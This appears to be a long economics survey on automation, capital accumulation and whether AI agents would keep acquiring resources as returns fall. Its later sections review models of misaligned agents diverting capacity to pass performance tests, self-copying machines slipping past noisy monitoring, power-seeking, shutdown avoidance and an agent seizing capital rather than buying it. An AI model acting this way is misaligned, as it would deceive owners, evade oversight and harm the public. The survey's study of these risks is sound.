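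Automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even if it lowers output. Suppose output is 100, capital receives 36, and human and artificial labour share the other 64. Half of all tasks are automated, the elasticity of substitution ε between the two kinds of labour is 2, and there is 64% as much artificial labour as human labour. Raising the automated share to 60% without changing the amount of either kind of labour lowers output, because it spreads artificial labour over too many tasks.

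| | Half of tasks automated | 60% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 97.2 |
| Human labour income | 35.6 | 28.3 |
| Income from capital and artificial labour | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| Savings from that income, if owners save half | 32.2 | 34.5 |

If maintaining and extending automation costs 33 a year, the owners' savings can cover it only after the change. The economy has become poorer, but continued automation no longer depends on workers' savings.

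An economy could reach breakaway and later need workers' savings again. If it exactly meets the condition, it stays in breakaway only if each further step of automation raises saving by at least as much as it raises the cost. In Edhan and Hellman's simplest version, automating further at a constant pace costs five times as much when 90% of tasks are automated as when 50% are, because fewer tasks remain. The cost rises less if the pace slows as the economy nears full automation.

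More artificial labour always adds to owners' savings, but its effect on human labour income depends on how easily it can replace human labour. When capital receives 36% of output, human labour income rises if the elasticity of substitution ε between the two kinds of labour is below about 2.8, and falls if ε is higher. Breakaway therefore does not necessarily mean that workers become poorer.

The breakaway condition assumes that people save a fixed share of each kind of income, however little their investments earn. In the economies described earlier, by contrast, a low return eventually leads savers to spend more and stop accumulating. Breakaway shows that there is enough money to continue automating, but not that owners would want to.

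### Automation in an Aiyagari-type economy

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) returns to an economy with precautionary savers. Households move at random between low-skilled and high-skilled work and cannot insure against the change. Firms choose how much to automate. Automation raises productivity and the value of high-skilled work, replaces low-skilled work, and causes existing capital to wear out or become obsolete faster.

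In this model, machines do not become workers as they accumulate, so the return on capital still falls and total capital is always finite. Bayraktar shows how much automation can change that total by comparing two scenarios, each with γ = 2 and an unusually high ρ of 15%. In the adverse scenario, automation destroys much low-skilled income, makes it harder to become high-skilled, and raises δ from 6% to 19%. In the favourable scenario, productivity rises more, low-skilled workers lose less, and δ rises only to about 7%.

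| | Adverse scenario | Favourable scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Change in capital | −20% | +63% |
| Change in output | −22% | +44% |
| Change in consumption | −51% | +18% |
| r without automation | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| r with automation | 0.1% | about 10.6% |

Nearly all of the fall in r in the adverse scenario comes from faster depreciation, since the return before depreciation only falls from 19.8% to 19.2%. Households still hold wealth worth almost two years of output, about the same as without automation, even though it now earns almost nothing. A high-skilled worker earns about 11 times as much as a low-skilled one, compared with 1.7 times before, so dropping to low-skilled work now means a much larger loss of income.

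If the same amount of automation instead made it easier to become high-skilled, capital would be 42% higher than in the adverse scenario and consumption would be almost twice as high. Bayraktar has no evidence that settles which assumption about skills is right, and he describes the adverse scenario as a stress test.

Even in the favourable scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation, because their wages fall and they own too little capital to share in the gains.

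Bayraktar also combines data on AI use, share ownership and spending to judge which scenario the United States resembles more. The country falls slightly on the adverse side of the boundary. This result assumes that exposed workers lose 2.5 cents in wages for every dollar that AI adds to the income of capital owners. If they lost 2.1 cents, the United States would fall on the favourable side.

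## AI agents that buy resources at market prices

In these models of automation, people do the saving, and AI is something they own. Suppose instead that AI agents earn income, buy computing power or shares in companies, and keep what they buy. Their demand would lower the return on capital just as household saving does. Whether the lower return would stop them from accumulating more depends on how closely they resemble the households in the models, which:

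- own assets and keep what those assets earn;
- discount the future, so that a low enough return makes saving unattractive;
- value an extra unit of resources less when they have more;
- face risks to their income that they cannot insure;
- are price-takers;
- respect property, and so pay the market price for whatever they acquire.

AI agents could differ from households on any of these points, but some of these differences would leave the limit in place. For example, an agent that faces no uninsured risk has no precautionary reason to save, but a falling return can still limit how much it accumulates.

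### Who would own the assets

A market economy relies on registering people and companies so that courts can hold them to their contracts. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents have no equivalent system and describe two ways to create one. One is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. The other is to treat agents like corporations, which can sue and be sued. A court would then need something to seize, so the agents would have to hold assets in their own names and under their own control.

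Even if every agent acts for a registered owner, it may not save as the owner's patience and dislike of risk would imply. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares the advice a language model gives households with the best plan in a standard model of lifetime saving. Under the best plan, spending barely falls after a job loss because the household draws on its reserve. The language model recommends spending that closely follows income. It also relies on rules of thumb, and 31% of the saving rates it recommends are multiples of 10%. If many people followed such advice, the asset supply curve could be quite different from the one economists compute for households that plan perfectly.

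### How patient are AI agents?

How much agents save on their own account depends heavily on ρ, their rate of time preference. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much as a textbook utility maximiser would, sometimes with recognisably human biases. They doubt that these results let economists simply relabel the agents in existing models as AI. Other experiments challenge the idea that language models have stable preferences, and findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Developers are also unsure what goal an agent has learned to pursue in training.

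In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured patience with a 27-question test that psychologists designed for people. Each question offers a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay. The answers give a number k, such that a sum D days away is worth 1/(1+kD) times as much as the same sum today. The value of k was 0.0016 for Claude, Gemini and the small open model Qwen3-8B, 0.0025 for the even smaller Qwen3-4B, and 0.013 for a human comparison group.

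At k = 0.0016, $100 a year from now is worth about $63 today, compared with only $17 at the human value of k. The language models were much more patient than people on this test, but even they discounted the first year at 58%, far above any ρ in the saving models. People who answer as the human group did still save at interest rates of a few per cent, so the test cannot be measuring the ρ that governs their saving. The test is also too coarse to distinguish between low values of ρ. The question that requires the most patience is a choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, a return of about 6% a year, so an agent with ρ = 4% and one with ρ = 0.1% would both wait for the $55.

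Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the two Qwen models a second test that varied the delayed sum until the model's answer changed. The average k for Qwen3-4B was 0.076, about 30 times the first estimate. When asked to reason before answering, Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 a week later. Larger models may be more consistent. In a separate test with deadlines, the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and a few others chose the only payment that could arrive in time at least 95% of the time, which shows that they can reason about time but not that they have a stable ρ.

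Other measurements also disagree. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's discounting closely follows a hyperbolic curve like the formula above. The saving models assume a constant yearly discount rate, but on this curve the rate falls for later years. At k = 0.0016, it is 58% for the first year, 37% for the second and 9% for the tenth. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested did not discount in any orderly way.

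Developers may be able to choose how patient an agent is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to the internal activations of one Qwen model, which multiplied the odds of it favouring the long-term option by about 3.4. If developers chose different levels of patience, the average level would matter less than the highest, because the most patient savers end up with most of the capital.

### Do extra resources lose their value?

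Households with a constant γ, the measure of relative risk aversion, value each extra unit less as they get richer. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a coin toss that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, and looked for the sure sum that each model treated as equivalent to the toss. The proportions match the earlier coin toss between 10 and 30, so we can translate the answers into γ if we treat the payoff as everything the agent has to spend. The table shows how far below the average each sure sum was.

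| Language model | Average payoff of $10 | Implied γ | Average payoff of $10 million | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | 0.4 | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |

The highest of these values are within the range economists use for people. But γ is not constant, since all four models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human caution from their training data, or that safety training makes them careful with large sums.

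Dollars in a hypothetical game may mean little to an AI agent, so Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that their winnings would determine how many extra processor cores they received, a resource an agent could use. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious than when nothing depended on the winnings. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed risk-neutral, as if each extra core were worth as much as the one before.

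In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found varying degrees of risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. They made each model choose between investments with a single word or letter, without reasoning first. This may explain part of the difference from the results of Mikaelson and colleagues, who found that older GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason. Neither study measures how strong an agent's precautionary motive would be. Buchanan and Foster describe each investment only by its average return and standard deviation, so their results cannot be used to measure prudence, the convexity of marginal utility that leads to precautionary saving. They also showed that developers can train a model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion.

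An agent with linear utility, u(c) = c, has no precautionary motive, because its marginal utility is always 1. It may still accumulate a great deal, because its Euler condition only compares βR with 1. It reinvests everything if r is above ρ and spends everything if r is below ρ. With r = 3% and ρ = 1%, it considers spending a century from now about seven times as good as spending today. A century later it would make the same comparison and wait again.

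If many such agents reinvest, r falls to 1%. With Aiyagari's production function, capital is then worth four years of output, and the agents no longer have a reason to add to it. Total capital is therefore limited even with linear utility, provided the agents discount the future and the return on capital can fall as low as their ρ. Prudent savers who had the same ρ and faced uninsured risk would push r below 1%.

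### Copies that share risk or act together

An AI agent could face large risks, such as losing its customers or its access to computing power. But copies of the same system may be able to insure one another more easily than households can.

Suppose that 100 copies of an AI agent each earn either 10 or 30 a year, depending on a coin toss, and that each wants a reserve of twice the standard deviation of its income, or 20. If they save separately, they hold 2,000 in total. If they pool their income and the coin tosses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 100, so they need a reserve of 200 under the same rule, and their precautionary demand for wealth falls by nine-tenths.

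Copies may also make the same mistakes at the same time, and Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors do not average out. If the correlation between any two copies' incomes is 0.5, the pool needs a reserve of about 1,420, so sharing risk cuts the required reserve by less than a third. The remaining risk is common to the copies. A shock that made every copy want a larger reserve at once would push r down suddenly, as in the credit squeeze that Guerrieri and Lorenzoni studied.

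Copies that coordinate their purchases are not price-takers either. According to the earlier formula for savers large enough to lower their own returns, a single owner of all the capital with ρ = 1% would stop accumulating capital at 1.4 years of output, compared with four years for many small savers with the same ρ. Separate agents may also learn to coordinate. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also describe evidence of the same behaviour in German petrol stations after 2017.

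No published model appears to treat AI agents as precautionary savers. In *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents produce and the company that runs them is the consumer. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) uses a learning algorithm to describe how households build reserves. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), AI agents have their own utility, but they trade products and services with people and one another.

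### How prices can restrain a misaligned agent

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, comes closer to the question because it shows how market prices affect an AI agent whose aims differ from its owner's. In the basic version of the model, the agent decides how to use computing capacity that a firm has already installed, and it does not accumulate anything.

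The agent puts an amount a of the capacity into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task. A software agent might spend capacity on passing its performance tests without building what the owner wanted. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity. After the agent has decided, the owner hires workers, and the firm produces.

The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. In Pinter's main example, each firm has one unit of capacity, and the agent maximises

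m × profit + 0.023 × ln(1 + b/0.1)

where m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep. For now, let m be 1. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would take from profit. The first units diverted add the most to the score.

Suppose all agents divert more capacity. Firms then have less useful capacity for their workers, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Useful capacity is now scarcer and the labour it needs is cheaper, so each remaining unit adds more to profit. That gives the agents a reason to divert less. In the example, they divert only about 1.4% of capacity.

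Even if every diverted unit added as much to the score as the first, the rising value of useful capacity would stop diversion at about 16%.

### Shared risk and a second stable outcome

Pinter then assumes that diversion can harm everyone. An agent's unauthorised actions might damage systems outside its own firm, or a failure might spread through systems that firms share. A common loss occurs with probability 1 − e^(−5X), where X is the total capacity diverted. In this example, the loss destroys 99% of output and reduces profits, but it doesn't lower the agent's score because the agent has already passed its tests.

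More diversion therefore lowers m, the share of profit that firms expect to keep, and makes useful work less attractive to every agent. In equilibrium, with a = 1 − b and X = b,

m × 0.2 × a^(−0.8) = 0.023/(0.1 + b)

The left side is the expected profit from one more useful unit, and the right side is the score from one more diverted unit. Three levels of diversion satisfy the equation.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of common loss | Output before the loss (no diversion = 100) | Profit from one more useful unit, before the loss | The same, allowing for the loss |
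|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 | 1.05 | 0.02 |

In the last row, useful capacity is five times as valuable as in the first because it is scarcer, but firms expect to keep only about 2% of what it earns. Each agent finds it worthwhile to divert heavily because the others do too. Small errors in agents' expectations shrink near the first and last outcomes but grow near the middle one, so an economy could settle at either the first or the last.

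An agent with a misaligned objective may also divert nothing. If the weight on the score is 0.020 or less, instead of 0.023, zero diversion is an equilibrium, because the first diverted unit would reduce profit by more than it adds to the score. High diversion is also an equilibrium at weights of about 0.0167 or more, and above about 0.027 it is the only one.

Shared risk also makes the shape of the agent's reward matter much more. If every diverted unit added as much to the score as the first, agents in this example would divert more than 99% of capacity with the shared risk and 16% without it.

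The numbers in the example are illustrative, and a loss of 99% of output is extreme. Pinter has no data on how much capacity agents divert, so he asked four language models for plausible values and received twelve sets of answers. The central values in each set imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is at most 1.3%. But the low diversion comes from the language models' own estimates of how much agents would divert without shared risk. With these values, shared risk increases diversion very little in Pinter's model. He could also get three equilibria by combining values from within the ranges in one set of answers.

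The second stable outcome also requires the common loss to reduce the agent's reward by a smaller proportion than it reduces profits. If the loss reduced both by the same proportion, it would not change the agent's choice between them.

### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Owners may install too much AI capacity because each anticipates that its own agent will divert some of it, but treats wages and the shared risk as given. If all owners expand together, they push up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. The wage effect is a pecuniary externality, like the effects of household saving on wages and returns.

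In Pinter's example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, although 0.86 would be best for people. The last bit of capacity costs 0.20 but adds only 0.14 in social benefit. Pinter proves that a small joint cut in capacity raises human welfare in any equilibrium where small errors in expectations die out, such as the low- and high-diversion ones above. In an equilibrium like the middle one, a small joint increase raises welfare instead.

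The result can also change if the economy has two sectors. Suppose the first makes software and the second makes consumer devices. If device producers install more AI capacity, devices become more plentiful and software relatively scarce. Software prices then rise, and agents in software firms return some of their capacity to useful work. In one example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the first sector and 0.25% in the second. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and makes people better off. When Pinter varied the weights that agents put on their scores, this expansion still helped in 25 of 27 cases. Expansion cannot reduce total diversion in this way if the two goods are close substitutes.

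A charge on AI capacity could therefore help in one sector and do harm in another. In the example, charging only the first sector raises welfare and charging only the second lowers it. Charging both equally raises welfare, as it did in all 27 cases. Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn its score without doing the work. If owners together shift a little spending from capacity to verification, people are better off.

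### One controller for many firms

Pinter also considers a single AI controller that directs the agents of many firms and is large enough to affect wages and the shared risk. This controller has a reason to divert more, because lower wages offset part of the profit its firms lose, and a reason to divert less, because it takes account of the common loss that its own diversion makes more likely.

Either reason can outweigh the other. In the example with three equilibria, without the shared risk, a controller of every firm would divert about 8% of capacity, compared with 1.4% when the agents act separately. With the shared risk, it would divert nothing. It would hold back only if it valued its firms' profits, because a controller that cared only about its score would have no reason to avoid the loss.

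In an extension with many periods, capacity does accumulate, but human households do all the saving. Because they have logarithmic utility and capacity lasts one period, they save a fixed share of their income whatever the risk, so none of their saving is precautionary. If a common loss destroys 20% of income, they install 20% less capacity for the next period. Useful capacity becomes scarcer, agents divert less of it, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. As households rebuild the capacity, diversion and risk rise again. Pinter leaves open whether households save too much in this version.

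### Machines that make more machines

Prices restrain Pinter's agents because they care about profit. The machines in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) follow fixed instructions, so prices can affect them only through the people who decide which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them.

Machines and a fixed supply of electricity produce output, which can be goods for people or new machines. Each machine lasts one period. Its software specifies a number h, where the first h units of the machine's output become copies of itself and the rest become goods for people. In the best outcome h is 1, so each machine replaces itself before producing goods for people.

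Suppose an error creates a few machines with h = 1.1. If buyers can't tell them from the others, these machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Their number grows by 10% each generation, so it doubles in about seven generations. Machines with an even higher h can then displace them. The only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines, and people consume nothing.

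The total number of machines still has a limit. Electricity is scarce, so each machine produces less as their number grows, and growth stops when each can produce only enough to replace itself. Households would reach the same kind of limit if they reinvested all output. A low return cannot stop the machines earlier, because they do not take returns into account.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can prevent this, because the price of machines with h above 1 can fall to zero. Their owners then earn nothing from the copies and do not supply enough electricity for the machines to multiply.

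Ely and Szentes's main result concerns buyers who see only a noisy signal of how many copies a machine has made. If the signal is at all imperfect, the only stable outcome is again the one with no human consumption. A machine that makes slightly too many copies is very unlikely to give a suspicious signal, so the risk is too small to cancel its advantage in numbers.

The theorem does not establish how quickly this happens. Suppose the error in the signal is at most 0.1 copies either way, with a density that falls linearly from a peak at zero error to zero at the limits, and buyers destroy every machine with a suspicious signal. A machine with h = 1.01 then has a 0.5% chance of producing a suspicious signal, so its descendants increase by about 0.5% each generation and double in about 140 generations. If the error is at most 0.01, even the fastest-spreading machines need about 14,000 generations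 to double, so better monitoring could delay the outcome for a very long time.

The proof also assumes that the largest errors are vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with h = 1.01 would have a 5% chance of being detected. Its descendants would then decline in number by about 4% each generation if buyers destroyed every suspicious machine.

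## AI agents that compete for relative position or seize resources

A falling return stops an agent from buying more of a resource once another unit yields too little to justify its price. This limit may fail if the agent wants the resource to keep it from rivals, since a lead over them can be worth as much when everyone is rich as when everyone is poor. It may also fail if the agent can take the resource without paying.

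### Rivals for a single prize

Economists call this kind of rivalry a contest, in which several agents spend resources to win something they cannot all have. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives lawsuits, wars, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games as examples. In the standard version, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the losers don't recover what they spent.

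Suppose the prize is worth V, one rival spends G and the others together spend H. Its expected gain is

V·G/(G+H) − G

One more unit of spending raises an agent's expected winnings by V·H/(G+H)². The agent stops spending more when this gain equals 1, the cost of the unit. If n identical agents compete, each spends V(n−1)/n², for a total of V(n−1)/n. The table shows the result for a prize of 100.

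| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As the number of rivals grows, each agent spends less, but total spending rises. The total stays below 100 because agents that expected to lose money would not compete.

Rivals also respond to one another differently than savers do. In most of the saving models, extra saving by others lowers the return and gives each household a reason to save less. In a contest between two rivals for a prize of 100, the best response to a rival that spends 4 is to spend 16. If the rival raises its spending to 25, the best response rises to 25. If the rival spends more than that, the best response falls, to 16 when the rival spends 64 and to nothing when it spends 100.

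The value of the prize limits total spending in other versions too. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) proves that average total spending never exceeds the prize in equilibrium, even if a small lead in spending almost guarantees victory. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) extends this limit to contests made up of many battles, though total spending gets closer to the full value of the prize as the number of battles needed to win increases.

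These results assume that the rivals calculate correctly, and people often don't. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several laboratory experiments in which participants often spent more in total than the prize was worth. AI agents that had learned to compete from human examples might do the same.

The limit also changes if spending makes the prize bigger. Suppose ten rivals compete for a prize that starts at 100 and grows by 0.5 for every unit they spend. They spend 180 in total, and the prize grows to 190. If it grows by 0.9 per unit, they spend 900 for a prize of 910. If it grows by 1 or more, spending has no limit. A race to develop a technology could work this way, because the rivals' research may make the technology more valuable to whoever controls it.

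Falling returns elsewhere in the economy can draw more agents into a contest. Suppose an agent can either compete for the prize of 100 or earn 4 from productive work. Five agents compete, because each then expects to gain 4. If the return on productive work drops to 1, ten compete, and their total spending on the contest rises from 80 to 90. So when many savers push down the return on capital, some of them may turn from investing to fighting over what already exists.

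### When rivals can take what others produce

In the contest described so far, the prize exists before anyone spends anything. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) also reviews models in which agents fight over what they have produced. Each agent divides its resources between production and weapons, and its share of total output equals its share of the weapons.

If two agents have 100 units of resources each, each puts 50 into weapons and 50 into production. With ten such agents, each puts 90 into weapons and 10 into production, so together they produce 100, which is what one agent could produce alone. Insecure property can therefore limit productive wealth much more tightly than a falling return does, and it leaves everyone worse off.

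Courts and police reduce spending on weapons. If the law protects 80% of what each of the two agents produces, they can fight only over the rest, and each spends 10 on weapons instead of 50. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that conflict still costs rich countries a great deal, mostly through non-violent means such as litigation and lobbying. They also show that prices in such an economy depend on how much power the traders have. An AI agent that paid for everything it acquired might therefore still have used its power to get a low price.

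Agents can avoid the losses from fighting by settling, but they may still arm themselves to get better terms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that patience can make a settlement less likely, because a victory may improve the winner's position for many years, whereas a settlement has to be renegotiated repeatedly. In the saving models, extreme patience led only to more capital and a lower return.

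### Saving for a share of future AI labour

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, studies competition among human savers. They believe transformative AI may replace all human workers and raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year, but they don't know when or whether it will arrive. If it does, the income workers used to earn goes to the households that control the AI, and richer households get control of more of the AI.

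A household with capital k receives AI labour in proportion to k^λ. If λ is zero, every household gets the same amount. A household that is 10% richer than the others gets 10% more if λ = 1, 21% more if λ = 2 and 46% more if λ = 4. This is the contest rule with wealth in place of spending, except that households keep their capital however much AI labour they receive.

Maresca sets γ = 1, β = 0.99 (so ρ is about 1%), α = 0.36 and δ = 2.5%. He takes the arrival date of transformative AI from forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The table shows interest rates in the first year after households come to expect transformative AI.

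| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Competition among savers raises the interest rate here, whereas it lowered the rate in the earlier models. Each extra unit of capital still earns less in production than the last, but it also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour, which a loan to another household does not. If the interest rate were low, everyone would want to borrow to buy capital, so the rate has to rise until they no longer gain by doing so. The interest rate therefore rises above the return that capital earns in production, whereas the two were equal in Aiyagari's economy.

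The claim is valuable because it lasts forever. By a rough calculation from Maresca's equations, a 1% chance that AI arrives next year initially adds about 10 percentage points to what households gain from holding capital. If households were less patient, with a ρ of 4% instead of 1%, it would add only about 4 points, because income in the distant future would count for less.

Households in the model respond by saving about 80% of output at first. Without the competition, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects real households to respond less.

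Because all households are alike and save the same amount, none gains a larger share of AI labour. Maresca compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less.

The comparison is less convincing if saving also pays for new AI capacity. Households' savings could fund data centres and chips, which might bring transformative AI sooner and increase the amount of AI labour. Maresca rules out both effects by assuming that the arrival date does not depend on investment and that the total amount of AI labour is fixed. He acknowledges that investment could affect the date, and he leaves it to future work to model AI labour that people can accumulate. If households could build more AI labour, they would not need to win it from one another, and the extra supply could lower what each unit earns. Some of the competition would then become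 ordinary investment with a falling return.

### An economy that runs on power

Maresca leaves open whether richer households get their AI labour through markets or through politics. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a "jungle" economy, devised by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which has no markets and lets any agent take everything from a weaker one. He adds an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a seemingly harmless goal that could lead to disaster. If this AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

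Gans then lets the AI start with no power and spend resources to acquire it. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, and reaching strength s uses up 30s² units. Each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, so the AI goes all the way to 1, spending 30 units and keeping 70. If reaching strength s uses up 100s² units instead, the AI stops at 0.5, where it has taken 50 units and spent 25, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its resources. The AI stops there because further strength would use up more than it brings in. Prices don't limit the AI, because it takes resources without buying them.

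Gans's main argument is that the paperclip AI might not seek power even when power is easy to gain. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose goal is to gain power. Once running, that AI is stronger than its maker, has different goals, and can take all its maker's resources. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches on a power-seeking AI. It can safely create a research AI, because a research AI has no power and would face the same problem if it tried to create a power-seeking one.

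The argument depends on the paperclip AI being unable to solve the problem that its human builders could not solve. The AI might try to give its assistant the goal of collecting resources for paperclips and then shutting down. Gans replies that the assistant could never be completely sure its work was finished, so it might keep running and gathering power just in case. But an AI would not create a conflict of interest if it copied itself exactly, goals included, or improved itself without changing its goals. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can do this, and he does not claim to know whether it can.

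Gans's AI is also certain to lose everything if it creates the power-seeking assistant. Suppose instead that it can either get 1 unit of resources through trade or create an assistant that will bring it all 100 units or leave it with nothing. If it values every unit equally, it takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 1%. With γ = 0.5, the chance has to be above 10%. With γ = 1 or more, it never gambles, because having nothing would be infinitely bad. The self-restraint Gans describes is therefore much more plausible in an agent that values extra resources less as it gets richer.

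Voluntary trade can make third parties worse off. If an AI buys large amounts of steel, it raises the price for everyone else who needs steel, even though each seller is happy to sell. This is a pecuniary externality, like the effect of household saving on other people's returns. Gans concludes that an AI without power can acquire resources only through voluntary trade, and that its existence therefore cannot make people worse off, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

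### When agents seek power by default

Gans gives his AI one particular goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is as likely to value one outcome as any other.

In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. An agent that can choose A, B or C has more power than one that can choose only A or B. It can never do worse, and it does better if it wants C most, so an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If an option widens the range in every direction, almost any agent will choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, because they help with nearly any goal.

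Real choices rarely offer more of everything, though, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank all of them and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will rule it out. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise its chance to 25%, because ruling out a different outcome would give it a chance of only 11%. We can't say which choice shows more interest in power unless we know what the agent wants.

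An agent that buys resources at market prices usually has to give up something else. As returns fall, it gets less for giving up the same amount, so the usefulness of resources becomes a weaker reason to expect it to buy more.

Tarsney's conclusion changes if the agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control over what happens. Such control would be at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's goals, and the agent might give up a lot or take large risks to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for such control and trying is dangerous, he thinks the general usefulness of power may predict relatively little. Falling returns matter most in such a world, since they depend on agents being too small to take over the market or ignore its rules.

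Tarsney also asks how far one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. Suppose several friends order a pizza together, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and none loses anything by it. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot block it. Agents with conflicting goals therefore have some reason to weaken one another, as rivals in a contest do. Tarsney leaves open how strong that reason is.

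### From useful resources to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that warnings about AI often move too quickly from the claim that resources would help agents achieve many different goals to the claim that agents will pursue them, and then to the claim that agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

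An AI agent might lack such scruples. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing in training, or a system learns a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to open chests with keys, but it later collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but doubts they will be large enough to make an agent sacrifice humanity. He notes that the cases so far mostly involve very simple systems, and that GPT-4o immediately refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research.

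The refusal shows that the model can identify a terrible plan when someone describes it, but this is weak evidence because an agent could identify a plan as wrong and still carry it out under pressure to finish a task. The point about simple systems is stronger, though it supports doubt more than it supports confidence that capable agents will be safe.

Thorstad also criticises theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, agents do best by keeping their options open. Being shut down leaves an agent with no options, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large "Dreamland", where the agent can move freely between countless harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If that is right, developers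 could easily make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would recognise that all these states are much the same, we can't predict what it will do by counting its options.

His broader objection is that training does not give AI agents random goals. If we shuffled a kind person's preferences, most of the results would be horrible, but that does not mean the person came close to being a murderer. Tarsney might not disagree, since he does not claim that real AI agents will have random goals. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably training produces the goals developers want, which neither the theorems nor the saving models can settle.

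Falling returns give Thorstad a further argument, because even an unscrupulous agent that finds resources useful for everything it does may stop buying them when the return falls to its rate of time preference. But falling returns do less to prevent theft. Suppose an agent has linear utility and a 4% rate of time preference, and capital that costs 100 earns 8 a year. That income is worth 200 to the agent, so it gains 100 by buying the capital and 200 by seizing it. If accumulation then pushes the return down to 4%, the capital is worth 100 to the agent. It gains nothing by buying the capital but still gains 100 by seizing it, minus the cost of the theft.
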